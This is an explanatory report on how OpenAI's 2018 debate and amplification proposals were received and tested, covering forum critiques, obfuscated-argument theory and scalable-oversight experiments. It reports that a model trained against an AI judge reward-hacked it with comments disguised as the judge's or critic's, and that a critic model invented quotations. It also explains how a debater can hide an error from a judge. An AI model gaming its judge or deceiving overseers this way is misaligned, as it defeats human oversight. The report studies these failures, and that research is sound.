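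"In review" implies that the authors had submitted the amplification paper by May, without identifying the venue. No submission record, decision or review has come to light for either paper. Many conferences publish reviews only for accepted papers, or not at all, so the lack of records is weak evidence of what happened.

The online bibliography *Geoffrey Irving* lists the debate paper as "CoRR, 2018", CoRR being the computer-science part of arXiv. It has the same kind of entry for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper that Irving also co-wrote, so it was not unusual for this group's papers to remain preprints. A later version of the debate idea, "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate", appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2024, according to ML Anthology's index of his papers, *Irving, Geoffrey*.

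The debate paper received expert criticism before it came out. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank the safety researchers Jan Leike, Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna for comments on early versions, and two OpenAI colleagues for detailed notes that included changes to the structure. They had also discussed the work at a retreat organised by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2018. This scrutiny was useful, and some of it came from outside the lab, but the authors chose whom to ask, and nobody could reject the paper. On the forums, critics like Yudkowsky had commented without being asked, and anyone could read what they wrote.

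In early January 2019, the amplification paper's abstract appeared on the forums as an instalment in a series of Christiano's posts, just before his post comparing amplification with AlphaGo Zero. Forum readers could now move easily from the posts to the paper, but people who found the paper on arXiv still had no route to the posts.

### What OpenAI told its readers

OpenAI was careful in announcing both proposals. In May, it described the debate results as "preliminary proof-of-concept experiments" and released the cat-and-dog website so that people could try the game. Three people could use it to get a feel for how hard it is to lie about a photo, although a few informal games prove nothing. The post also included sample games from the digit experiment. OpenAI deliberately chose them so that the liar won half, because those games were more interesting, even though this made the method look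 less reliable than it was. The post gave the liar's actual win rate as 11.1%.

OpenAI was blunter in its October announcement, saying that amplification was "in its very early stages" and had been tested only on "simple toy algorithmic domains". It was presenting the idea "in its preliminary state" because the idea might prove to be a scalable approach to safety. The post ended by inviting interested readers to apply for a job.

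The abstract of the amplification paper gives a different impression of the same five puzzles. It says the results show that amplification "can efficiently learn complex behaviors". It mentions "algorithmic environments", which would warn a specialist, but not that a short program stood in for the human expert. The body of the paper explains this clearly, but many people read only the abstract, and the word "toy" appears only on the blog.

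In the debate abstract, Irving and his co-authors are more open about what nobody knew. They say that whether debate works depends on unanswered questions about people and tasks, and they promise to focus on the method's potential weaknesses. But they give the headline 88.9% result without mentioning that the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, which accounted for about half of the improvement. The paper's results table shows the game with and without this rule. In their conclusion, they describe debate in natural language, the version they actually cared about, as a "proposal only".

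## How did people outside OpenAI respond in 2018 and 2019?

Few people outside OpenAI wrote responses to either paper in 2018 or 2019. Most of those who did already worked on AI safety or followed it closely.

### Three academics and a journalist

The clearest reactions from outside that circle are in *How can we be sure AI will behave?*, an early May 2018 MIT Technology Review news article about the debate proposal. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University, who studies ethical issues in AI, said the work was at an early stage but held promise. He described the goal as building AI systems that can explain their decisions. Many researchers were working on that in 2018, but debate has a slightly different purpose. A debater's statements have to survive an opponent's attack, and they may have little to do with how the debater reached its answer.

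Ariel Procaccia, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called debate very interesting and potentially useful but suspected it contained a contradiction. He said the agents may need "a solid grasp of human values in the first place" to debate questions about values in a way that a person can follow, so using debate to teach them those values would be "putting the cart before the horse".

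The paper has a possible answer, because the judge supplies the values in OpenAI's design. An agent arguing about transit doesn't have to know at the start how much disruption a cheaper system is worth. It can point out that construction will keep people along the route awake for two years, and the planner judging the debate decides how much that matters. Both agents gradually learn from her verdicts what she cares about.

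This doesn't fully answer the objection. Agents that have learned very little about human values will argue badly, and the planner can't teach them much by choosing between two bad arguments. The problem looks smaller now than it did in 2018, since language models learn a lot about what people value from ordinary text before anyone trains them to debate. But an agent that has learned the planner's values could also use them to flatter her.

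Iyad Rahwan of MIT's Media Lab warned that two AI systems might get into a circular argument. The limit on turns would end such a debate, but the judge might hear the same claims several times before then. Rahwan also expected the researchers to run into "very tricky issues very quickly", starting with automated argument in natural language. Nobody had solved that problem at the time, but language models have since removed the obstacle.

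These three experts were answering a journalist, so their comments don't show that they would have taken an interest in the paper on their own. The journalist also assured *MIT Technology Review* readers that AI systems able to deceive and outwit people, as in the films *Ex Machina* and *Her*, were still a long way off.

### People who tried the game

Some of the interest was unprompted. On 9 May, six days after the announcement, Beth Barnes of the University of Cambridge gave a seminar on OpenAI's proposal in its engineering department. She compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury, and asked people to bring laptops so they could play the cat-and-dog game. The seminar was part of a series called Engineering Safe AI, so the audience was probably already interested in safety, as Barnes was. She was a researcher at OpenAI when Filan (2021) interviewed her about debate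 for the podcast AXRP three years later.

On the same day as the seminar, a forum user called Vaniver published a detailed account of playing the game. He had won several times, partly because he knew a lot about cats and dogs. In one game he truthfully argued for a tortoiseshell cat and won by pointing out its coloured patches, a colouring that dogs can't have. He worried that a judge who had never heard this rule would have to take his word for it. A confident liar could make up a similar rule about dogs, and revealing a pixel wouldn't expose the lie.

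He also found that single pixels settled fewer disputes than he had expected. Whiskers are good evidence for a cat, but one light pixel could be a whisker, white fur or a reflection. The shape of the pupil was the only feature that worked reliably. If one player draws a tall, narrow box around the pupil and the other draws a square one, they must disagree about at least one pixel.

Vaniver doubted that subjects other than images would offer many disputes of this kind. He imagined two agents arguing about whether a drug lengthens life by clearing out old cells or shortens it by killing too many cells at once. The agents might agree on every measurement and disagree only about what the measurements imply, in which case the judge might need to know as much biology as they do.

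In another game, played in his office while he was away, two players debated an ambiguous drawing. One believed it showed a cat and the other a dog. Both thought they had the liar's role, so each argued for the opposite of what they believed. The judge had no clear factual disagreement to catch, and the players would still have disagreed if both had argued honestly.

These games revealed weaknesses that the digit experiment couldn't, because the debaters in that experiment had no way to invent a rule about dogs. Vaniver was more optimistic about debate after the games than after reading an early draft of the paper. He still worried that debate's success depended on toy examples, and he expected it to play only a small part in making AI safe.

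Rohin Shah started *The Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly summary of safety research, while he was a PhD student at Berkeley (EA Forum, *Alignment Newsletter*). He made Vaniver's post the highlight of issue #6 (Shah 2018). He wrote that he had at first found it "quite unintuitive" how debate picks out one path through a tree of arguments, and that concrete examples would have helped. Shah had commented on the paper before it came out, so if he found this difficult, readers new to the subject probably did too.

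### Questions from forum readers

Wei Dai "really liked" the debate paper, especially the complexity theory, the long list of worries and the comparison with amplification. But he thought debate would be about as difficult as amplification and that their difficulties were highly correlated. If so, the two proposals don't give researchers two independent chances of success. Irving replied, in a forum comment Wei Dai posted for him, that it was too early to tell how the two methods would compare in practice.

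One of Wei Dai's objections was that debate puts answers at a disadvantage if they rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose one debater, Alice, offers ten pieces and says how confident she is in each, as the debate paper suggests. Even if she is honest and careful, she will be overconfident about some of them. Her opponent, Bob, can pick five, think about each for twice as long as she did, and attack the one where she was furthest off. Christiano was relatively optimistic that somebody could find a mechanism to fix this.

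Wei Dai also saw a drawback to keeping statements short, which the paper recommends as a protection against manipulation. An agent that writes a computer program may need to explain the whole design to show that the program is good. If short statements don't allow that, the agent will learn to write programs whose virtues are easy to argue for, such as speed or small size. Irving accepted that this bias exists, but said one could also call it a "bias towards answers that we can be confident of". He thought the important question was whether it would make answers misleading or only less precise.

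Wei Dai also wondered what a debate would look like if honesty were the best strategy, since both agents would then give the same answer. Irving replied that once both have given the same true answer, the rest of the game doesn't matter. He was more concerned that, close to that point, the agents might settle on agreeing with each other even when their answer is slightly wrong. He said this needed much more thought and experiment.

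Wei Dai asked why companies don't already use debate to choose between suppliers if it works. One commenter replied that suppliers have too much private information. If one lies about what its product is made from, a rival can't prove otherwise without knowing how the product is made. Two AI agents would start with the same information, but they might not stay equal. One could run a long calculation before the debate and lie about the result, and the other might not have time to repeat it.

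Gordon Seidoh Worley, another forum user, had been working on a rival idea and was sceptical of debate from the start. He objected to the rule against switching answers, because Bob's case for Bali might make Alice, who chose Alaska, realise that Hawaii is better than both. Worley preferred a single agent that argues for an answer, argues against it, then proposes a better one. Training weakens this objection because the agents play many games. If Alice keeps losing with Alaska, she has a reason to start with Hawaii, and users see only her opening answer.

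Worley skipped the paper's section on experiments because it seemed "mostly irrelevant to my interests". He said the paper left him even less sure that debate would work and, strangely, slightly more confident in amplification.

The forum discussion was thoughtful but small. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the LessWrong forum, shows how many points readers gave each post and how many comments it received. These are the totals as of 2025:

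| Post | Date in 2018 | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to OpenAI's debate announcement | 5 May | 27 | 14 |
| Vaniver's account of the game | 9 May | 35 | 12 |
| Worley's commentary | 10 May | 12 | 4 |
| A technical question from Christiano | 5 May | 83 | 70 |

In his post, Christiano asked whether the smallest program that solves a problem could contain a part with its own goal. The post drew more than twice as many comments as the three debate posts combined, and some of the comments on debate came years later.

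People rarely linked to the thread about OpenAI's debate paper, either. By the end of 2019, one forum post and five comments had linked to it, and three of those comments appeared within the thread's first week. Others may have linked directly to the paper.

### Amplification and the DeepMind team

The amplification paper drew almost no comments when its abstract appeared on the forum in January 2019. This is probably weak evidence of how appealing readers found the method, since they had already argued about it for years and had gone over Yudkowsky's critique the previous May.

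Soon after the paper came out, Shah wrote in his newsletter that the paper and its blog post were his "new favorite" explanation of how iterated amplification works, because they made a short, clear case for it as a way to get a good training signal. He warned that they left out much of Christiano's thinking and covered only one training method.

DeepMind's Jan Leike made a similar comment a few weeks later. Vika (2018), in *New safety research agenda*, announced DeepMind's reward-modeling paper on the forum on 20 November, and Wei Dai asked whether the paper's plan was a subset of Christiano's. Leike, the paper's first author, answered that he wasn't entirely sure, and that other people seemed to struggle with Christiano's agenda as well. He found the new amplification paper and Cotra's guest post the clearest accounts of it.

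So the paper did help two informed readers. But Leike rated a blog post just as highly, which suggests he valued a clear explanation more than the format of a research paper. He was also far from a typical machine-learning researcher, since he had worked with Christiano on the 2017 preferences paper and commented on an early version of the debate paper, and Christiano had given feedback on Leike's own paper.

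Leike listed debate, AlphaGo and his own team's method as examples of amplification, and added, "It's not obvious to me what isn't." Christiano replied that amplification was a very general framework that covers any procedure that alternates between amplifying and distilling, whether or not it involves a person. He said debate doesn't strictly fit this description, although he and Irving expected that either both methods would work or neither would.

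Christiano also worried that he might have made it harder for other researchers to get credit, such as those at DeepMind, who he understood had developed their method mostly on their own. He had introduced the framework mainly as a tool for analysis and not as "a flag planting exercise", but now thought it had probably been naive to expect to keep the two separate.

Their method, recursive reward modeling, starts as the 2017 work did, with a model that learns a reward from human feedback. When a task becomes too hard for a person to evaluate, agents trained on easier tasks help with the evaluation. In Leike's example, one agent proposes a plan x, a second agent points out its largest weakness y, and a person decides whether the plan is still good enough. If φ(x, y) means that the plan passes, the first agent succeeds when

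∃x ∀y φ(x, y),

which has the same form as a debate with one statement and one reply. Leike noted the similarity, but said that the person stays more closely involved and the agents don't have to communicate in text.

In 2018, researchers at another lab adopted a similar plan, which is the strongest sign from that year that another lab took the general approach seriously. Leike said that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compared the plan with amplification in several places. Their adoption of it is weaker evidence that OpenAI's papers persuaded them, because they had developed their version largely independently and some of them already knew the OpenAI authors.

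Wei Dai was glad the overlap meant more people would work on these ideas, but disappointed that DeepMind didn't seem to have an approach that could succeed if Christiano's failed. He also questioned the plan's assumption that the person giving feedback was a safe guide. He argued that people's judgment is reliable only in a narrow range of situations, and that a powerful AI system could quickly change the world enough to put them outside that range. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was beyond the paper's scope.

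### Beyond the safety researchers

There is very little sign that other machine-learning researchers discussed the papers. No thread about either one has turned up on Reddit or Hacker News, where people often discuss new research. There may be more discussion on Twitter, where many researchers talked about papers.

By September 2019, at least one paper on an ordinary machine-learning problem had cited the debate proposal. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019) is about getting a system to pick out the parts of a text that support a particular answer to a question. Its related-work section describes this as a form of debate and cites Irving and his co-authors. The setup closely resembles the digit experiment, since the agents in both choose which pieces of real evidence to show a judge. The same passage also cites 2018 work in which Chen and colleagues found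 that evidence-based debate made crowdsourced labels more accurate, so OpenAI wasn't the only group interested in debate as a way to improve labels.

*Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (January 2020) uses two agents and a judge to check facts in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. One agent argues that a proposed fact is true and the other that it is false. Each argument is a path through the graph, such as a chain of links from a player to a team to a city. The judge evaluates each path separately, then adds up the results to decide whether the fact is true.

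Adding up the evidence avoids Wei Dai's problem with weak arguments, since no single bad path has to decide the outcome. But the judge in this system learns from facts already labelled true or false, while OpenAI's researchers had proposed debate for questions where nobody has those labels.

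## Did later research bear out what the papers proposed?

Research since 2018 supports part of the debate proposal. Theorists found a serious flaw in the original game and have partly repaired it. In recent experiments, an AI critic often helps a weaker judge. Researchers have tested amplification much less. Nearly all of this work used new evidence rather than the digit experiment or the five puzzles.

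### Questions that favour the liar

Irving and his co-authors hoped that two evenly matched debaters would do best by telling the truth. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019), both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined when this is true. Their mathematical model draws on the digit game's setup but not its results. Debaters take turns revealing facts about the world, as they revealed pixels in the digit game. They cannot lie about a fact, and the judge updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, but she will hear only a limited number of facts.

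Debate can fail even under these generous rules. Suppose the judge must decide whether all ten bridges on a bus route are sound. She starts out giving each bridge a 50% chance of being sound, and she will hear five facts from each debater. All ten are sound, and Alice says so, but she can show this for only five of them. Bob says that at least one is unsound and spends his turns on irrelevant facts. The judge still doesn't know about the other five bridges, so she gives Alice's answer a 1 in 32 chance of being right, and Bob wins.

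A liar can also stall. If Bob points out that a tunnel on the route floods, Alice has to use a turn to show that it has pumps. With enough such objections, Bob can exhaust the judge's patience before Alice makes her own case. On some questions any single fact can reverse the answer, and the judge may keep changing her mind until she has heard them all.

The truth wins if the debate is long enough for one debater to reveal every relevant fact. Debate also works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each side then presents its strongest evidence, and the judge's error depends on what both sides had to leave out. This makes Wei Dai's worry about weak evidence more precise. If Alice's case consists of a hundred small points and Bob's of five big ones, a short debate favours Bob.

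Kovařík and Carey also identified a warning sign in real debates. If the result changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. Their model can't show how many real questions resemble the one about the bridges.

### An error that neither side can find

OpenAI's own researchers found the most important problem. In 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported on debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. The researchers wanted judges who reasoned well but didn't know much physics, so each judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

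Researchers found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could say something vague and later claim whichever meaning was most convenient. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate continued. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers instead used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

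The researchers had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of those two statements is false. But if he could tell which one, whatever the value of X, he could find the factors, and he can't. He can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and Alice can make the same objection to his correct proof that the number isn't prime.

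Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge for long, because Bob could explain that his test is much simpler than factoring. But a liar can hide an error in more ordinary arguments too. To defend a false claim F, she picks a related claim A that is as likely to be true as not. She then asserts both A and that A implies F. Exactly one of these is false. She splits each of them in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 small claims. Only one is false, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of catching her.

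The 2018 theorem avoided this problem by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power, and Irving and others had already raised the general difficulty with that assumption. The new finding was that ordinary people could construct such arguments for all the physics questions in the study, and that these arguments looked much like honest ones.

The honest arguments were also hard to judge. One already had about 30 steps when the debaters had written out less than half of it, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to find any flaw, or robust enough to survive a few. They believed many important decisions don't have arguments like that.

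### Repairing the game

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed doubly-efficient debate, in which a debater must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent can then search the steps for a flawed one. They proved that an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments also stays fixed as the argument gets longer. If a model drafts a contract, a person has to judge only a few sentences, whether the contract is ten pages long or a thousand.

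This removes the places where a debater could hide an error. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a calculation that is short for an AI system may be far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge. The original game was attractive because the debaters could skip most of those steps.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) restored the skipping in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Irving did this work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In the new game, Alice still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If neither of them can locate a flaw, Bob wins.

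In the RSA example, Bob can assign a 50% probability to each of Alice's two claims. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't reliably say which probability is wrong. Bob needs about as much computing power as Alice and doesn't need to know more about the factors than she does.

The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their steps. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. If she is right but has only a delicate argument, she loses, which the theorists prefer to accepting a delicate argument that might be false. Three of the current co-authors also found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early version of the paper.

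In October 2026, the same three and Brown-Cohen published a simpler game in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 comparable cities gained passengers after building the first transit design, and lists 66 that did. If most of the 99 did not, at least 17 cities on her list are wrong, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a wrong one by checking a city from the list at random. But if Alice lists only 50 cities, a single wrong entry overturns her majority, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. The new rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

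In this game, honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and this is guaranteed for every question, not just on average. The theorists also proved that no game that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on the same problems. The limits of debate are now much clearer. It suits conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence, but has trouble with long arguments in which every step has to be correct.

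These proofs take human judgment as the standard of correctness, so they don't cover cases where people judge the small claims badly. They also don't show that training will find the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play the prover-estimator game, and the models drifted into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. But the models had about a billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about how stronger models would behave.

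### Stories that the judge couldn't read

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the next experiments, which also used people. Researchers at New York University used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues let the debaters read the whole passage but showed the judge only the quotes the debaters chose, and debate helped.

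Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that the researchers told the expert which answer to defend, and that this answer was right only half the time. A judge who always believed the expert would be right equally often. The study supplies the comparison with a single adviser that the digit experiment lacked, but the comparison isn't very demanding, since a real adviser wouldn't have to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

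Skilled human debaters helped judges in 2023. Debates between copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, didn't have the same effect, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

By 2024 language models were capable enough to test debate. Khan and colleagues had them debate passages that the judge couldn't see, and weaker judges became more accurate. Choosing more persuasive arguments for both debaters improved accuracy further. *Confirmation bias* reports the opposite for consultancy, where one model argues unopposed. Judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and their accuracy fell. Together these results are good evidence for a central idea of the 2018 debate paper, that an opponent can make persuasive skill helpful to the judge rather than harmful.

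Much of that help may have come from quoting the right passage, a weakness these experiments share with the digit game. Debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the whole text.

Most of these studies also left out the step that theorists care about most, in which the debaters narrow the dispute to one small claim. Anthropic (2023) dropped this step and had the judge consider the entire argument. It also trained the judge on questions with known answers, which may well produce a better judge. But the experiment then tests whether hearing two sides helps, not whether a judge can settle a huge argument by looking at one small piece of it.

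### Judges who can see the whole problem

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (NeurIPS 2024), went beyond tasks that hid a passage from the judge. They used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and compared debate with consultancy and with judges who answered on their own. When no information was hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

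*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) bears on why debate helps some judges and not others. The study tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score, out of 100, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

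| Task | Stronger model, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Change in judge's score compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 |

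The small changes in the second and third rows could easily be chance. In the other three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. This made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution, without making them much more likely to reject a right one. In the second and third rows, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but it is plausible that a critic who knows no more than the judge has little to add.

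Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the 2018 theory, every extra turn lets the judge settle harder problems, but here a single critique provided almost all the benefit. Arcadia Alignment, another research group, found a more mixed pattern in 2026. It had a model write 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and selected those a weaker judge liked best. On coding problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions less accurate. Showing the judge a critique of each solution fixed this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on coding problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

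Arcadia Alignment also selected the critiques that were best at changing the judge's mind, to imitate a critic trained to win. These were not clearly better than ordinary critiques, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The self-play contest central to the 2018 proposal may therefore matter less than having a critic, at least for problems where one critique can expose the error.

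Some researchers doubt that judge accuracy is the right measure. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other ways of supervising AI systems, and they propose a common benchmark. According to *Confirmation bias*, they want to measure how strongly a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving. This is closer to what the 2018 paper promised, because a judge could be fairly accurate overall and still reward one very effective kind of lie.

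*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how oversight changes as models improve. In debate, the overseer acting as judge performed better as its general ability rose, while the performance of the system trying to mislead it stayed constant. When the overseer was weaker than the system by a fixed amount, debate succeeded more often than the other three kinds of oversight studied. But all four succeeded less often as the supervised system got stronger.

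### Training by debate, eight years later

The 2018 paper proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments before 2026 only had already trained models argue. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was an early exception and again used the hidden QuALITY passages. In August 2026, a Google DeepMind team including Rohin Shah, who had reviewed the debate proposal in his newsletter in 2018, published a much closer test of the original idea.

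In the DeepMind experiment, a model playing Alice solves a competition-style maths problem, and the same model, playing Bob, criticises her solution. A smaller model that doesn't change during training votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes are for her, Alice gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

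They compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes alone. Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Her reward kept rising while her answers got worse. She started inserting comments made to look as if the judge or Bob had written them. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%.

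With Bob, Alice improved more slowly but stayed close to her best level. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The steadiness matters more than the small gain of two percentage points, because without an answer key nobody can tell when a model has passed its peak and training should stop.

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. The researchers told him to confirm correct solutions but rewarded him only when Alice lost, so he learned to attack every solution. With a weakened judge, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. They limited critiques to 150 words, which worked but left Bob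 less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Some of the wrong critiques come from the format, which made the critic attack even correct solutions. In the 2018 game both agents choose their own answers, so Bob could agree with a correct solution. But wrong critiques also appeared in similar experiments by Wells and colleagues in 2026, where the critic learned to mislead the judge even as the other model's solutions improved.

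"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed that training might produce both truthful debaters and better opening answers. The DeepMind result is evidence for better opening answers, at least for maths, but against truthful debaters. The better answers are still useful because a user sees only the opening answer. Untruthful debaters would be a more serious problem on tasks where Bob's misleading critiques push Alice towards answers that are easy to defend rather than right.

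A model may also find it hard to convince a judge of the truth. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. Bob improved only slowly, although it could learn to recognise correct solutions. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

Mathematical analysis and human debates followed within about two years of "AI safety via debate", and OpenAI itself ran the most important of the early human tests. Useful debates between AI systems didn't come until 2024, and training on problems that were still difficult for a capable model didn't come until 2026. "AI safety via debate" had said that language models weren't ready, and the delay suggests that this was the main obstacle to testing.

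Researchers still disagree about how strong the new evidence is. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey published the month after DeepMind's results, calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate against other methods for AI agents. That judgement seems too harsh on the experiments but right about agents, whose tasks often have no checkable answer. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, large-scale training for mathematical reasoning has already used a similar arrangement, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

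### Can people judge a debate?

The first concern raised in the 2018 paper was that people would believe whatever they already wanted to believe. DeepMind had used a model as the judge, but Carro and colleagues tested this concern with people. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and recruited 507 participants across five experiments. Participants chose between two claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic.

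Debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Because the debate group started lower, the gap of about 9 percentage points between the final scores is a more cautious estimate of debate's advantage. People can correct a mistaken belief by reading a debate, but 57.6% is not far above guessing, and a training signal this noisy would need many judgments to be useful.

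"AI safety via debate" suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, and Carro and colleagues later found that a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the case was riskier. When the AI judges were all of the same kind, a lone judge with the right answer switched more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer. In more varied panels, lone judges with the wrong answer switched more often.

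AI judges benefited much less from the debates than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance. Both models started with far more correct answers than the people, so they had less room to improve. Still, the 2018 paper planned for a model to replace the human judge in most of the training, and these results make it risky to assume that a debate format that works for people will also work for a model.

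### What remains of amplification

There is less evidence about amplification than about debate. Ought's film-review experiments and OpenAI's book summaries showed that splitting up a task can help a little, but that one misleading part can spoil the overall result. Neither tested the full training loop that the October 2018 paper describes. No later experiment comparable to DeepMind's debate training is known.

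Obfuscated arguments also cause trouble for amplification. In a comment on *Debate update*, the researchers explained that the equivalent problem arises when a question is split into parts that include some the model can't answer. The planner might divide her transit question into 50 reasonable parts, and the model might get 49 right and guess at the last one. Her combined answer would look the same as one in which all 50 were right, and she could tell the difference only by unpacking the whole tree. A reader later asked whether this was why interest in amplification had declined so much, and received no reply.

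The method also depends on people to split tasks into parts. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes this as hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposes training a strong model to split them into parts that a system of roughly human ability can judge. Similarly, in the newer debate games, Alice splits the task, and Bob has a reason to object if she does it badly.

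## Did OpenAI's name change how the proposals were treated?

OpenAI put its name on both proposals in 2018, yet researchers have tested debate far more than amplification. The name can't explain that difference, but it may have helped both papers get attention. In several peer review experiments, experts judged the same work differently when they knew that a famous person or a well-known company had produced it.

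### What reviewers do when they can see the names

In 2017, WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, sent each submitted paper to four reviewers, only two of whom could see the authors' names and employers. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports that seeing these details multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company.

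If a paper has a 50% chance of a favourable review from someone who can't see the names, multiplying the odds by 2.10 for a top company's name would raise that chance to 68%. A 25% chance would become 41%. The researchers calculated that effects of this size were equivalent to improving the paper's quality by 0.57 to 0.92 standard deviations.

The researchers ended the experiment before the conference made its decisions so that it wouldn't affect any paper's fate, which meant they measured reviewers' scores, not acceptances. Reviewers also told the conference which papers they wanted to review, and someone who could see the names might have asked for a paper because they liked the author's earlier work. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design. It also mentions an observational study that found a preference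 for top-ranked institutions at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect with a single finance manuscript. Vernon Smith, who has a Nobel prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher, wrote the manuscript. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejecting it, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

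These reviewers had all accepted an invitation that named nobody, so Smith's fame couldn't have affected who agreed to take part. The researchers tested that effect separately by naming Smith or Inoua in other invitations. *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*, a conference abstract on the same experiment, reports that 38.5% of the people who answered an invitation naming Smith agreed to review the paper, compared with 28.5% for Inoua and 30.7% when the invitation named nobody.

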